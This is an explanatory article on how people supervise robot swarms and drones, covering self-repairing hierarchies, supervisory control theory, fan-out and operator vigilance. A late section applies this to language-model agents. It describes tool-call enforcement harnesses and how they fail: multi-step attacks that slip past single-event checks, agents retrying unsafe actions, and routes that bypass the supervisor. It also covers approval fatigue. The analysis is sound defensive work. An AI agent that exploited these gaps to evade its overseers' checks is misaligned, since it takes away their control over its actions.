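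The operators' scores are less impressive when compared with those of autonomous swarms. A simple program, in which robots wandered at random and went to any source they sensed, averaged 847 points with 100 robots. Operators using selection beat it only on maps with obstacles, by 719 to 695. On the open map and the two-room map, it collected more than either human group. A more advanced program, in which robots repelled one another to spread out and were drawn to sources, beat both groups on all five maps.

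Kolling and colleagues caution that writing a good program is much easier for a known, simulated task than for a real mission, in which a person may have to judge whether a target matters at all. Experienced operators among the system's developers also scored much higher than the participants. Even so, the participants spent much of their effort on spreading robots out and stopping them at sources, which the robots could do better by following rules. In the flood survey, it would make sense to leave that work to the drones and save the supervisor's attention for decisions that depend on information the drones lack, such as which street has a care home.

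### Hierarchies that robots form and repair

A supervisor can direct a swarm through its leaders, but the swarm then depends on them. Zhu and colleagues, whose work is described below, note that earlier swarms with explicit leaders kept the same ones after launch, and that these were usually chosen by hand. A failed leader could therefore leave its followers without direction. A Brussels laboratory and its partners have developed robots that build their own hierarchy and replace the robot at the top.

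*Mergeable nervous systems for robots* (Mathews, Christensen and colleagues, 2017) describes small wheeled robots that grip one another and then move as a single body. The connected robots form a tree. Each robot has one parent except the one at the root, called the brain, which makes the decisions. Each robot stores a description of itself and of all the robots below it.

When one body attaches to another, its brain gives up its authority to the other body's brain. A single message describing the new part then travels up the tree, and each unit on the way adds its own place in the structure. Once the message arrives, the remaining brain can use every sensor and wheel in the larger body. It sends general commands, such as to retreat from an object, and each unit calculates how to move its own wheels. Reports get shorter on the way up because each parent combines its children's data before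 passing them on. A unit's computing load therefore depends much more on how many children it has than on the total number of units.

The tree does take time to react. In the worst case, the unit furthest from the brain senses something, and the news has to travel all the way up and the response all the way down:

reaction time = 2 × longest path from the brain × delay per link.

With a delay of 0.1 seconds per link, a ten-unit robot with a longest path of five needs up to one second. By the same formula, a line of 60 units with the brain at one end would need about 12 seconds, while a compact body of 60 would need only about one. The intervention window in the greenhouse example was 10 seconds, so the long line would miss it even without counting the time a human needs to react.

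If the brain stops working, the robot repairs itself as follows:

1. In normal operation, the brain regularly sends a signal called a heartbeat, which also tells the units what to do in case of a fault. Each unit acknowledges the heartbeat and passes it to its children.
2. When the brain fails, its children stop receiving heartbeats and treat it as faulty. Units further down wait a little longer, so that they don't all react to the same failure.
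3. The children detach from the failed brain. Each becomes the brain of its own part of the tree, which it already has a description of.
4. The parts join up again, and all but one of the new brains give up their authority.

Mathews and colleagues demonstrated this with eight units in a Y shape. They injected a fault into the brain, and its three children detached and then merged into a new robot as close as possible in shape to the original. In a second test, they injected a fault into another unit, and the robot dropped the affected part and recruited two replacements. These tests show that the procedure can work, but not how often it would succeed in practice.

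The heartbeat also detects only total failure. Each unit must detect its own partial faults, by whatever method its designers provide. A brain that misreads its surroundings but keeps sending heartbeats therefore stays in charge.

*Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms* (Zhu, Oguz and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to drones and ground robots that have no physical connection. Each robot starts as the brain of its own one-member system and carries a map of the structure it should help to build. When it meets another system, it can accept recruitment, give up its role as brain and join the other system's tree. Systems grow by merging this way, and a brain can also split its system into several independent ones.

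The brain sets the goals and the shape of the tree but communicates only with its direct neighbours. Sensor information passes up from robot to robot, and movement instructions pass down. *Centralization vs. decentralization in multi-robot sweep coverage with ground robots and UAVs* (2024) uses the system to search an area and explains how it keeps the robots in formation. The brain chooses its own path, its children position themselves relative to it, and they serve as reference points for their own children. A robot can still briefly depart from its instructions to avoid a small obstacle.

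If the robot acting as the brain fails, the nearest robot replaces it at once and continues with the same structure and mission goals. This is possible because all the robots run the same program and can fill any position. Zhu and colleagues ran five kinds of mission with real robots, which had no satellite positioning or remote control station, and also simulated swarms of up to 250 robots.

For the 60 drones, such a system would largely solve the problem of the stalled squad in the table. But the successor inherits the old brain's goals, so replacing the brain does not correct a mistaken goal. An intruder who took over a working brain could also misdirect the whole system, as with a central controller. Because the robots in these missions ran without a control station, the experiments do not show how a human supervisor would find out which drone is now the brain and send it new orders.

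### When to switch structure

Robots that can form a hierarchy also need a rule for when to form one. *Trade-offs of Dynamic Control Structure in Human-swarm Systems* (Kelly, Soorati and colleagues, 2024) compared three arrangements in a simulation with 25 robots on a square 100 metres wide. Events appeared at random, mostly near the centre, and robots had to reach each one and observe it for 200 seconds, or less if several observed it together.

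- In the decentralised version, robots wandered at random, told nearby robots about events and headed for any event they observed.
- In the hierarchical version, a robot that sensed enough events around it stopped and became the root of a tree. Passing robots joined the tree. Once a minute, the root moved its least useful outer member to a better position, and members that saw no events for a while left.
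- In the switching version, which Kelly and colleagues call hybrid, a robot formed a tree only if the number of nearby events reached a threshold. Below the threshold, it simply went to the event, as in the decentralised version.

The switching swarm did best on both measures:

| Structure | Median wait before a robot observes an event | Messages to the operator per second |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | 42.1 seconds | 9.9 |
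| Hierarchical | 34.0 seconds | 4.5 |
| Switching | 26.4 seconds | 3.9 |

The hierarchy thus cut waiting by 19 per cent compared with the decentralised swarm, and switching cut it by 37 per cent. The paper's abstract gives 19.2 per cent as the hybrid's advantage over a centralised system, but in the results that figure is the hierarchy's advantage over the decentralised swarm. The abstract also reports a 23.1 per cent reduction in messages, but these medians give a reduction of about 13 per cent against the hierarchy and 61 per cent against the decentralised swarm.

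Trees reduce the number of messages because the root combines its members' observations into one report. They shorten waiting times mainly because the root moves badly placed robots. When Kelly and colleagues removed that step, so that the tree only held robots in place, the median wait rose to 45.9 seconds, longer than when robots wandered without a hierarchy.

The switching swarm benefited from forming trees later. The purely hierarchical swarm tended to build its first trees too far from the centre, where a few early events had occurred, and then needed time to move them. The switching swarm performed best when robots waited for three or four nearby events before forming a tree. With a much higher threshold, they rarely formed trees and lost the benefit of coordination.

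These numbers come from a favourable setting. The events stayed concentrated in one region, the robots could not collide, and the experiment did not test failed roots or jammed links, which are among the main reasons to avoid a hierarchy. No human took part. Kelly and colleagues used the number of messages as a measure of the operator's mental load, but a root's combined report may take longer to understand than a single robot's sighting. The trees also required more messages within the swarm. In the flood survey, rescuers would have to set the threshold before knowing how the calls for help were distributed, and a setting that suits a crowded neighbourhood may not suit scattered farms.

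### Swarms outside the laboratory

Armed forces and their suppliers often use the word swarm for groups of drones that a person or a lead drone directs. Bates and Quick (2025) object to this usage in *Drones Aren't Swarming Yet*, writing in August 2025, after interviewing at least a hundred specialists, that they had seen no evidence of true drone swarming anywhere. By their standard, drones in a swarm must keep a shared picture of the situation and decide jointly, without a central controller or a designated leader. That excludes drone light shows, leader-follower teams and a hundred drones under one operator. DARPA used the word much more loosely when it called its OFFSET exercises swarm experiments.

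In an example battle between two groups of 500 drones, a single operator directs the first group's formation, while each drone in it picks a nearby enemy for itself. The drones in the second group agree on who takes which target, so they don't waste ammunition on the same one. They can keep doing this when jamming cuts the links to headquarters, provided that the short-range links between drones still work.

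Bates runs a company that licenses the kind of software the article recommends, so she has a commercial interest in the argument. The article compares its ideal swarm to an ant colony, but ants coordinate without agreeing on a shared picture, and Scharre uses them to illustrate fully decentralised control. The objection to a single point of failure is strong against a fixed lead drone but weaker against the system of Zhu and colleagues, in which another robot can take over. Armed forces would still need to know whether that replacement works under jamming and attack.

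## Supervisors derived from formal rules

Field trials can show that a swarm kept to a rule in the observed runs, but not that it always will. In supervisory control theory, a designer describes everything the machines can do and what they must not do, and an algorithm calculates a supervisor that keeps them within the rules in every case the description covers. The control engineers Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed the theory in the 1980s with applications such as manufacturing in mind. It was received coolly. In *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018) recall a journal reviewer who declared that finite automata, the simple state diagrams on which the theory rests, "have no place in control engineering".

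### Events a supervisor can and cannot disable

The theory describes a system by the sequences of events it can produce. For a drone, one sequence might be "start approach, finish, start approach, fail". The basic version records the order of events but not the time between them, so it cannot represent an intervention window. *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1989) divides events into controllable and uncontrollable ones. A supervisor can disable (prevent) a controllable event but has no influence over an uncontrollable one, such as a breakdown or a lost data packet.

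After each event, the supervisor decides which controllable events to disable next, but it never forces an event to happen. Wonham and his co-authors chose the word "supervisor" because engineers usually think of a controller as forcing actions. A supervisor in this theory only sets limits, whereas the flood survey's supervisor also sets goals.

A supervisor that can only forbid cannot enforce every rule. The rules it can enforce exactly are those that meet a condition called controllability. Let L be the set of all sequences the system can produce, and K the set of sequences that the rules allow. K̄ contains the sequences in K and all their beginnings, and Σᵤ is the set of uncontrollable events. K is controllable if

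K̄Σᵤ ∩ L ⊆ K̄.

The left-hand side contains every allowed beginning followed by one uncontrollable event, provided the system can produce that combination. The condition requires all of these sequences to be allowed too. This means that if the system has followed the rules so far, no event that the supervisor cannot disable may break them.

A supervisor that disables everything it can is often safe but useless, as when it prevents collisions by keeping every drone grounded. The goal is therefore the least restrictive supervisor, which follows the rules and permits every sequence of events that any other supervisor following them would permit. Ramadge and Wonham (1987), in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, reduced the search for a supervisor to finding the largest controllable set of legal sequences. In the basic theory there is only one such set, because merging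 controllable sets produces another controllable set. If no uncontrollable event leads out of either of two sets, none leads out of the two combined.

In *On the Supremal Controllable Sublanguage of a Given Language*, Wonham and Ramadge showed how to calculate the largest set of behaviors within the rules that a supervisor can enforce. The algorithm starts with every behavior the rules allow, removes any that an uncontrollable event could turn into a violation, and repeats this until nothing changes. If nothing is left, no supervisor can enforce the rules.

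### Two drones and one landing pad

Suppose that two of the survey drones share a pad where a crew changes their batteries. Each drone is waiting, on approach or lying broken on the pad. The model adapts one of Ramadge and Wonham's examples, a machine that is idle, working or down, and has four events:

- Start: a waiting drone begins its approach. The supervisor can disable this.
- Finish: the drone lands, gets a new battery and takes off to wait again. The supervisor cannot disable this.
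- Fail: the drone breaks down and ends up on the pad. The supervisor cannot disable this either.
- Clear: the crew removes and repairs the drone, which then waits again. The supervisor could disable this, but never has a reason to.

Two drones with three states each have nine joint states. The first rule is that both drones must never be on approach at once, which forbids one of the nine. The designer checks whether an uncontrollable event can lead into the forbidden state. The uncontrollable events, finishing and failing, both take a drone off its approach, so neither can. The rule is therefore controllable as it stands. Only a start can lead directly to a violation, so the least restrictive supervisor refuses a start while the other drone is on approach and permits everything else.

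This supervisor always follows its rule but still permits an accident. Once drone 1 has broken down on the pad, it is no longer on approach, so the supervisor allows drone 2 to start towards the blocked pad.

The rescuers therefore replace the rule with one that forbids either drone to be on approach while the other lies on the pad. The new rule allows both to approach together because they can avoid each other in the air. Let s be the sequence "drone 1 starts, drone 2 starts", which obeys the rule and so is in K̄. If drone 1 then fails, the failure breaks the rule, and the supervisor cannot disable it. The sequence s followed by the failure is in L but not in K̄, so the rule is not controllable.

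The calculation therefore removes the state in which both drones are on approach, although the rule allows it. It stops after a second check finds no uncontrollable event that leads into that state. The supervisor has to block the second start because that is the last event it can disable before the failure violates the rule. It has to do this even though the failure usually does not occur.

| When a drone asks to start, the other is | Rule: never both on approach | Rule: never on approach while the other lies on the pad |
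|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Permit | Permit |
| On approach | Refuse, because the start would break the rule | Refuse, because a failure could then break the rule |
| Lying on the pad | Permit | Refuse until the crew has cleared the pad |

Designers usually also require a system to be nonblocking, meaning it can always still complete its task. Here that could mean that both drones can always return to waiting. If the crew cannot reach the pad, the drones can never both be waiting again after a failure, so the calculation removes the states with a broken drone. Because failures are uncontrollable, it must also remove the approaches that precede them, and the supervisor ends up disabling every start. The drones are safe but never get a new battery. The designer at least learns this before the flood, and can change the rule or find a pad that the crew can reach.

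### A manager with a simplified model

The person running a large survey doesn't want to follow every approach to its many pads. Zhong and Wonham (1990), in *On the consistency of hierarchical supervision in discrete-event systems*, added a second level for such cases. An operator controls a detailed model of the real system, while a manager above controls a simplified one. The manager's control is only virtual, because disabling an event in the simplified model has no effect unless the operator can produce the same result by disabling real events.

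Suppose the manager's model of the pad has only two events, "battery changed" and "pad blocked", and its designer marked both as controllable. A rescue helicopter may soon need the pad, so the manager disables "pad blocked" and lets battery changes continue. The model allows this, but the operator cannot carry it out, because every battery change begins with an approach, and once an approach has started, nobody can control whether it finishes or fails. The operator can either permit approaches and risk a blocked pad, or refuse them and stop the battery changes. Even refusing new approaches may not keep the pad clear if one is already under way when the order arrives.

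Zhong and Wonham call the missing property hierarchical consistency. In a consistent hierarchy, the lower level can deliver exactly the behaviour the manager chose in the simplified model. Wonham and colleagues describe how, without consistency, the lower level generally ends up more restricted than the manager expected. This happens when the operator stops all battery changes to keep the pad clear.

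The remedy is to add detail to the upper model. If the manager's model also includes "approach started" as a controllable event and treats "pad blocked" as uncontrollable, the manager can detect that the original order is impossible and choose between the batteries and the helicopter. But each added detail enlarges the upper model, and Wonham and colleagues warn that it can become even larger than the lower one, which defeats the purpose of having it. Experts at the 1983 workshop suspected that an extra level could produce wrong commands, and the landing pad example shows one way this can happen even if every message arrives correctly.

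### Supervisors on real robots

Lopes, Trenkwalder and colleagues (2016), in *Supervisory control theory applied to swarm robotics*, put formally derived supervisors on physical robots. Each robot runs its own supervisor, a program that restricts its next actions, so no single supervisor oversees the whole swarm. The designer draws diagrams of what a robot can do and what it should do, treating movements as controllable events and sensor readings as uncontrollable ones. A software tool called Nadzoru combines the diagrams and generates the control code.

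In the largest experiment, 600 small robots called Kilobots had to form groups around leaders. Each leader's numbers of green and blue followers could differ by at most one. The diagram for this rule has three states: balanced, one blue too many and one green too many. When a leader has one blue follower too many, its supervisor disables offers to blue robots until a green one has joined.

Lopes and colleagues ran ten trials of each task with each type of robot:

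| Task | Robots | Time limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form balanced groups | 600 Kilobots | 10 minutes | Groups formed as intended, judged by eye |
| Separate followers of different leaders | 42 Kilobots, or 26 larger e-pucks | 5 minutes | Followers separated as intended, judged by eye |
| Gather in one place | 40 e-pucks | 15 minutes | The working robots gathered every time, but in five trials one to three robots stopped responding |
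| Push 20 objects together | 5 e-pucks | 10 minutes | About as good as an earlier controller for the same task |

The proof guarantees only that the supervisor in each robot obeys its specifications and cannot deadlock. Lopes and colleagues had to test whether groups form, because that also depends on how hundreds of robots meet and exchange messages, which the model of a single robot does not include. The proof also does not cover errors in the functions that connect each event to a motor or sensor, which developers still write by hand. The basic theory determines which actions a robot may take but not how often it should take each one. In *Probabilistic Supervisory Control Theory (pSCT) applied to swarm robotics*, Lopes, Trenkwalder and colleagues proposed an extension that includes probabilities.

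Miyauchi (2024), in *Multi-Operator Control of Connectivity-Preserving Robot Swarms*, applied the theory to swarms that several people share. The operators move around an area without global communication. The robots help them with their tasks while forming a chain that relays messages between operators. Operators can request robots from one another, and the robots travel along the chain. In a study with 52 participants, sharing robots reduced the swarm's energy use and let operators switch between working alone and together, but it slightly increased their workload. In simulations with up to six operators and 144 robots, the robots formed communication networks of near-optimal length. Miyauchi also tested the system on physical robots, with both simulated and human operators.

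### Too many states and missing reports

The calculation is efficient relative to the number of states, but that number grows exponentially with the number of machines. Wonham and colleagues give the example of ten machines with five states each, which have about 10 million joint states. Forty drones at the landing pad, with three states each, would have 3⁴⁰, or about 12 billion billion.

Designers can often avoid listing all these states, for example by calculating a separate supervisor for each rule from only the parts of the system that the rule affects. For the balanced groups, this reduced the total number of supervisor states in each robot from 130 to 79. However, separate supervisors can conflict. If one makes drone 1 wait for drone 2 and another makes drone 2 wait for drone 1, neither drone ever lands. Checking that such conflicts cannot occur may require the exponential calculation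 again.

Another method is to count resources. The two-drone calculation shows that no drone should start its approach while another is on approach or broken, and a single ticket can enforce this rule for forty drones. A drone takes the ticket when it starts its approach and returns it when it finishes. If the drone fails, it keeps the ticket until the crew clears the pad. This method avoids listing the drones' joint states because the pad's rule can be expressed as a count. Many other rules can't be expressed this way, so the method doesn't work for them.

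A supervisor also needs information about what has happened. If drone 1's report that it has finished never arrives, the supervisor has to treat the drone as still on approach. According to Wonham and colleagues, when a supervisor cannot observe every event, there may be no single least restrictive solution, and computing even a good one can be intractable. Ramadge and Wonham add that there may also be no best solution in versions of the theory that include communication delay. Swarms on unreliable radio links commonly face both unobserved events and communication delay.

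### Rule enforcement for language-model agents

The guarantee also depends on a correct model of what the agents can do. Lopes and colleagues could write one for a Kilobot, which has only a few movements and kinds of message. A language-model agent with command-line access can delete a file in many ways, and disabling an event called "delete file" blocks only the commands that the event covers. There is also no complete model of how such an agent will respond to the text it reads.

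Current rule enforcement for these agents uses the simplest part of the theory, which is blocking listed actions before they happen. A program checks each tool call the language model proposes against a set of rules and refuses any that break one. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (Gu and Zhu, 2026) discusses several examples, including AgentSpec, which enforces rules that users write, and Progent, which restricts an agent's tool privileges. The paper points out that neither computes a least restrictive policy from a model that includes uncontrollable events.

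Without that calculation, obeying the list does not guarantee that the swarm avoids a violation. At the landing pad, a developer might turn the second rule directly into a list with one entry, which blocks a start while the other drone lies on the pad. Both drones can then approach together, and if one fails, the swarm breaks the rule even though the program blocked everything on its list. Similarly, *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) reports that checks on single events miss attacks that consist of a sequence of tool calls, and that such attacks succeed on frontier models. Some enforcement methods offer a weaker assurance, and *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) lists one that attaches statistical bounds to its predictions.

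Gu and Zhu try to recover the guarantee by modelling the workflow instead of the language model. In designing their supervisor, they assume that the agent may propose anything at any time. They treat the agent's tool calls as controllable, and tool results, human decisions and outside incidents as uncontrollable. An agent can use each human approval only once.

Gu and Zhu's main example is an agent that releases new software. An incident may freeze all releases after a rollout has begun, much as a drone may fail after it has begun its approach. They calculated that a safe release is possible only if the rollout includes a later step that the supervisor can still refuse, as a two-phase rollout does.

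The result holds for the running system if the model starts in the right state, follows every step correctly and classifies every unsafe state as forbidden, and if no action or outside event bypasses the supervisor. Any of these four assumptions can fail in ordinary ways. For example, the interface may treat a command to delete the live database as one that deletes a test copy, or the agent may reach the deployment service directly from a command line.

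The least restrictive supervisor can also issue more refusals than a stricter one, because a language-model agent can respond to a refusal by asking again. Gu and Zhu illustrate this with an agent that can reach its goal directly or through a "room" where it may propose an unsafe action. The room itself is safe, so the least restrictive supervisor lets the agent in and then refuses the unsafe action each time the agent proposes it. If the agent tries to enter half the time, and proposes the unsafe action nine times out of ten once inside, their formula gives an average of 4.5 refusals per task. A stricter supervisor that never lets the agent in averages one. Both supervisors are safe, but every retry requires another call to the language model. These figures assume that refusals do not change the agent's behaviour, though with real agents they may.

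Even if all four assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only which actions happen, in what order and how often, not their content. A permitted message may contain a stolen password, and a human may approve a patch with a hidden back door. Gu and Zhu leave such cases to a separate check of each call's content and to tests and human reviewers. Developers can also use a monitor agent, which relies on judgement instead of fixed rules but provides no formal guarantee.

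## How many agents one person can supervise

A person may struggle to steer three drones by hand but manage fifty that only need to be assigned a district to search. The limit depends largely on how long each agent can work alone and how much of the supervisor's time it takes when it needs help. Researchers combine these two times in a measure called fan-out, the number of agents one person can supervise before performance falls.

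### Neglect time and interaction time

Neglect time is how long an agent can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to set it going again. Olsen and Goodrich proposed fan-out in 2003, and *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* attributes the usual formula to Crandall and colleagues (2005):

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time.

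Suppose each survey drone can search for 9 minutes before it runs out of assigned ground, and the supervisor needs 1 minute to assign more. After assigning ground to the first drone, she has time to do the same for nine others before the first one finishes. Her fan-out is (9 + 1) / 1 = 10 drones.

This schedule works only if no two drones ever need her in the same minute and she always knows which one is next. In practice, a drone may wait while she helps another, or because she hasn't noticed that it has stopped. Cummings and colleagues, who studied people controlling several unmanned aircraft, therefore added waiting time:

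fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

With no waiting, this gives the same result as the first formula. With 2 minutes of waiting per interaction, it gives 9 / (1 + 2) + 1 = 4.

Waiting also changes which improvements help most. With no waiting, an interface that halves interaction time raises fan-out from 10 to 19. With 2 minutes of waiting, the same interface raises fan-out only from 4 to 4.6, while an alarm that cuts waiting by a minute raises it to 5.5.

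The second formula is still an approximation because it counts all waiting as the supervisor's own time. That is right when she spends the 2 minutes working out what a drone has been doing, but when the drone is only queueing while she helps another, the formula underestimates how many drones she can supervise. Queues also get longer as more drones share one supervisor, so a designer can't use waiting times measured with four drones to predict how she would cope with ten.

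The number of drones one person can supervise also depends on the acceptable level of performance. If the rescuers don't mind a drone flying over the same roofs twice, its neglect time is longer and one person can supervise more drones. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) note in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* that the limit varies too widely with the task, the interface and the swarm's behaviour for a universal number to be practical.

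### How effort grows with the number of agents

Fan-out assumes that each further agent adds the same amount of work. A more general approach is to count the decisions and actions that a task requires of the operator, and see how the count changes as the swarm grows. Three tasks in the flood survey show the possibilities:

| Task | Growth | 10 drones | 40 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline the district to search | Constant | 1 outline | 1 outline |
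| Confirm one sighting from each drone | In proportion | 10 sightings | 40 sightings |
| Check every pair of drones for conflicting landing times | Faster than the number of drones | 45 pairs | 780 pairs |

Outlining a search area takes the supervisor one action, however many drones will search inside it. Sightings add work in proportion to the number of drones, because each drone searches independently and produces its own. Landing times add work faster than that, because the supervisor has to compare each drone's time with every other drone's, and four times as many drones make more than 16 times as many pairs.

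Even two robots can be demanding to supervise when they must coordinate closely. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* retells an example by Lewis and colleagues in which two robots push on the corners of a box. The operator has to keep switching between them to move the box and straighten it. Neither robot has much useful neglect time, because what it should do next depends on the other.

Designers can often move a task into a row of the table that requires less work from the supervisor. The single ticket for the landing pad does this by preventing conflicts without anyone comparing pairs of drones. But the workload stays lower only while the automation works. If the ticket system fails, the supervisor has to compare the landing times herself.

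### When the operator should leave the swarm alone

More attention from a supervisor can also make a swarm perform worse, an effect called neglect benevolence. Swarm behaviours take time to settle because each robot reacts to neighbours that are still moving. An order that comes too early reaches the robots before they have finished arranging themselves.

Suppose forty drones take off from one street and spread into a line to sweep a strip of farmland 1 kilometre wide. The line widens by 250 metres a minute until the supervisor orders the sweep, which fixes its width. Each pass along the strip takes 10 minutes. If she gives the order after 1 minute, the line is 250 metres wide, so the drones need four passes and finish 41 minutes after takeoff. If she waits 4 minutes, the line spans the whole strip, so they need only one pass and finish 14 minutes after takeoff.

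Fan-out assumes the opposite, that performance declines during neglect until the supervisor restores it. In this example, the line performs worst just after take-off, when the supervisor should leave it alone. A rule that sends her to whichever group is performing badly would send her there at the wrong time. She can't ignore the line indefinitely either, because every minute she waits after the fourth is wasted. A single neglect time can't describe this pattern, so the designer needs to know how the swarm's performance changes over time and when an order would help.

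### One commander and a hundred robots

In November 2021, two teams took large swarms to a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base, for the last field exercise of DARPA's OFFSET programme, where one person controlled each swarm. Northrop Grumman's team reports in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* that one user controlled 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. The other team, led by the defence contractor Raytheon BBN, also measured how hard commanders had to work when using its system, CCAST. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude emphatically in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can.

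The CCAST commander stood in a room with no view of the swarm and wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the town as a three-dimensional model. The commander gave orders called tactics, such as surveying the outside of a building. A central program, the dispatcher, turned each tactic into instructions and could pick suitable vehicles nearby. The vehicles planned their own routes. They looked for printed tags that stood for people, explosives or intelligence. Some tags could "neutralise" a vehicle, which then had to stop its task until a medic revived it.

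Two commanders took turns. A chest strap recorded their heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone recorded their speech. Neural networks used these data and the noise in the room to estimate mental, physical, hearing and speech workload. Adams and colleagues combined these estimates with a value for visual load into an overall score every five seconds. They counted a score of 60 or more as overload.

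Over twelve shifts, 377 of 12,181 usable estimates (3.1 per cent) reached the overload level. The published figure of 3.2 per cent is the ratio of overload estimates to normal ones. No estimate was low enough to count as underload.

The measurements have some large gaps. Adams and colleagues expected vision to be a primary part of the commander's load, but the headset left no room for an eye tracker. They instead took the visual component from a model of one person supervising a single large drone. The noise meter kept failing, and they replaced its bad readings with random values near the average. Stress also appears to have inflated the estimates of physical load. These errors bias the result in different directions, so the true share could be higher or lower than 3 per cent.

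The number of vehicles was a poor predictor of overload. The shift with the highest share of overload (72 of 761 estimates, or 9.5 per cent) took place in a hotel conference room on a rainy day, with only 26 simulated vehicles. The longest unbroken overload lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds, while the radio network was failing and the commander was trying to get orders through to simulated vehicles.

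The day of an official visit was also hard. The team wanted to have 91 real vehicles moving at once and keep them busy for half an hour. After a launch, the commander normally waits while blocked vehicles find their own way out, a practical form of benevolent neglect. This time the commander stepped in early to get the swarm out over the town. Overload appeared in 70 of 432 estimates (16 per cent) while the visitors watched, and in 57 of 1,216 (5 per cent) after they left.

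One commander later described feeling "red lined" when it was no longer safe to let the dispatcher choose the vehicles. The dispatcher did not distinguish real drones from simulated ones, and launching a real one by mistake could have endangered the safety crew. The commander therefore had to pick out simulated drones individually, so an order that normally takes the same effort for any number of drones took more effort with each drone added.

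### What "a single human" leaves out

Both commanders were core developers of the system who had been on the project since 2017 and used the interface for three to eight hours a week. During one shift, the display failed to show an order that the commander had just given, and the commander fixed the software on the spot, which few fire brigades could expect of a drone operator.

Other people did much of the physical work. They laid out the vehicles, changed batteries that lasted 10 to 20 minutes, watched for danger in the field and kept the dispatcher running. Someone had to walk through the launch area with a Bluetooth device to revive neutralised drones. Another team member told the commander which plan or tactic to use. Both commanders said that talking to colleagues added to their workload. Northrop Grumman's single operator had similar support.

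The team also made many decisions before the shift began. It wrote mission plans and tested them in simulation, so the commander could send out dozens of vehicles with one signal. One commander said running a plan took fairly little work. But the interface offered no real way to change a plan during the mission, so the commander had to respond to new information with separate orders.

On the day of the visit, the commander deployed 74 different real vehicles in the first 35 minutes, many of them more than once. The count reached 103 only after the team added 30 simulated vehicles. Adams and colleagues measured the commanders' workload but not how often they overlooked something, so the results show that the work was bearable but are little evidence of how well the commanders monitored the vehicles.

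The exercise therefore shows that one expert can direct a swarm of about this size when other people prepare and maintain it. The support staff matter as much as the commander when a rescue service is deciding how many people to hire.

Adding a second commander may not halve the work. In the final shift, two commanders split the town, with 190 real and simulated vehicles available. One wore sensors, which gave no estimates of overload, and reported a lower workload. The other reported a higher workload, partly because it was hard to tell which commander had caused something near the boundary.

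### When the swarm changes size

Fan-out does not account for changes in the number of agents, but drones break down, leave to change batteries and return. Hunt and colleagues tested whether a supervisor's workload depends on how large the swarm was a moment earlier. They recruited 34 people online to watch seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours. Partway through each clip, one drone vanished, and participants had to name its colour and rate their mental workload from 1 to 7. The researchers compared clips that had the same number of drones but followed a smaller, equal or larger swarm.

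The first study, with 16 participants, used swarms of 4 to 20 drones whose size changed by two drones at a time. A swarm that had just grown generally felt no harder than one that had stayed the same size, and sometimes easier. A swarm that had just shrunk felt no easier, and sometimes harder, as if some of the earlier load remained. Accuracy hardly changed.

The second study, with 18 participants, included much larger jumps in the number of drones. When the number changed by eight or more, the differences in workload faded, but accuracy fell after increases and rose after decreases. Hunt and colleagues had predicted that larger jumps would move workload further from its usual level. The workload ratings showed the reverse, but the researchers still count the prediction as supported because they believe that a large jump shocks people into a mental reset. Participants described surprise and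 panic, but the experiment did not test the reset separately.

The drop in accuracy may matter more to a rescue team than the ratings. After a large increase, people saw less but did not report an unusual workload, so asking operators about their workload may not reveal the problem. Hunt and colleagues suggest adding robots in small steps and removing them in larger ones. Ten drones returning from a battery change, for example, could rejoin in pairs. The advice is tentative because the participants only watched. The researchers acknowledge that software could do most of the watching, and that real operators spend more of their time assigning tasks and handling new problems.

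### Why people watch badly

An operator who has enough time to watch a swarm may still miss important events. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that designers who automate a job because people are unreliable often leave those same people to monitor the machine. According to vigilance research she cited, even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens.

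Bainbridge also described how automation weakens an operator's ability to take over. As the automation improves, she does the task by hand less often, so she loses practice and no longer has a current picture of the process. But she has to take over when a situation arises that the automation cannot handle, which is when the task is unusually difficult.

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested how well people take over decisions when automation fails. Participants made navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that recommends or makes decisions from stored rules, at levels of automation ranging from none to full. When the system failed, those who had worked with full automation took longer to decide for themselves and understood the situation less well, although they had noticed the basic facts. The loss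 was smaller when people had kept some part in the decisions. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the likely cause was the shift from actively working through a problem to passively receiving an answer.

People may also rely on a machine's output instead of checking for themselves, which researchers call automation bias. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students monitored instruments in a simulated flight, some with a highly reliable computer aid and some without. When the aid missed an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without it. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though accurate instruments in front of them contradicted it.

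A flood supervisor could make both errors. She might send help to the chimney that the software marked as a survivor, or overlook a real survivor it did not mark. Requiring her approval cannot catch the second error, because a survivor the software missed generates no approval request.

### Approval prompts for AI agents

Coding agents produce many requests for approval. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, traditionally asked before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these prompts.

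Even a perfect reviewer would approve 97 per cent of commands if that share were safe, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. To test reviewers more directly, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work in a special coding environment. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

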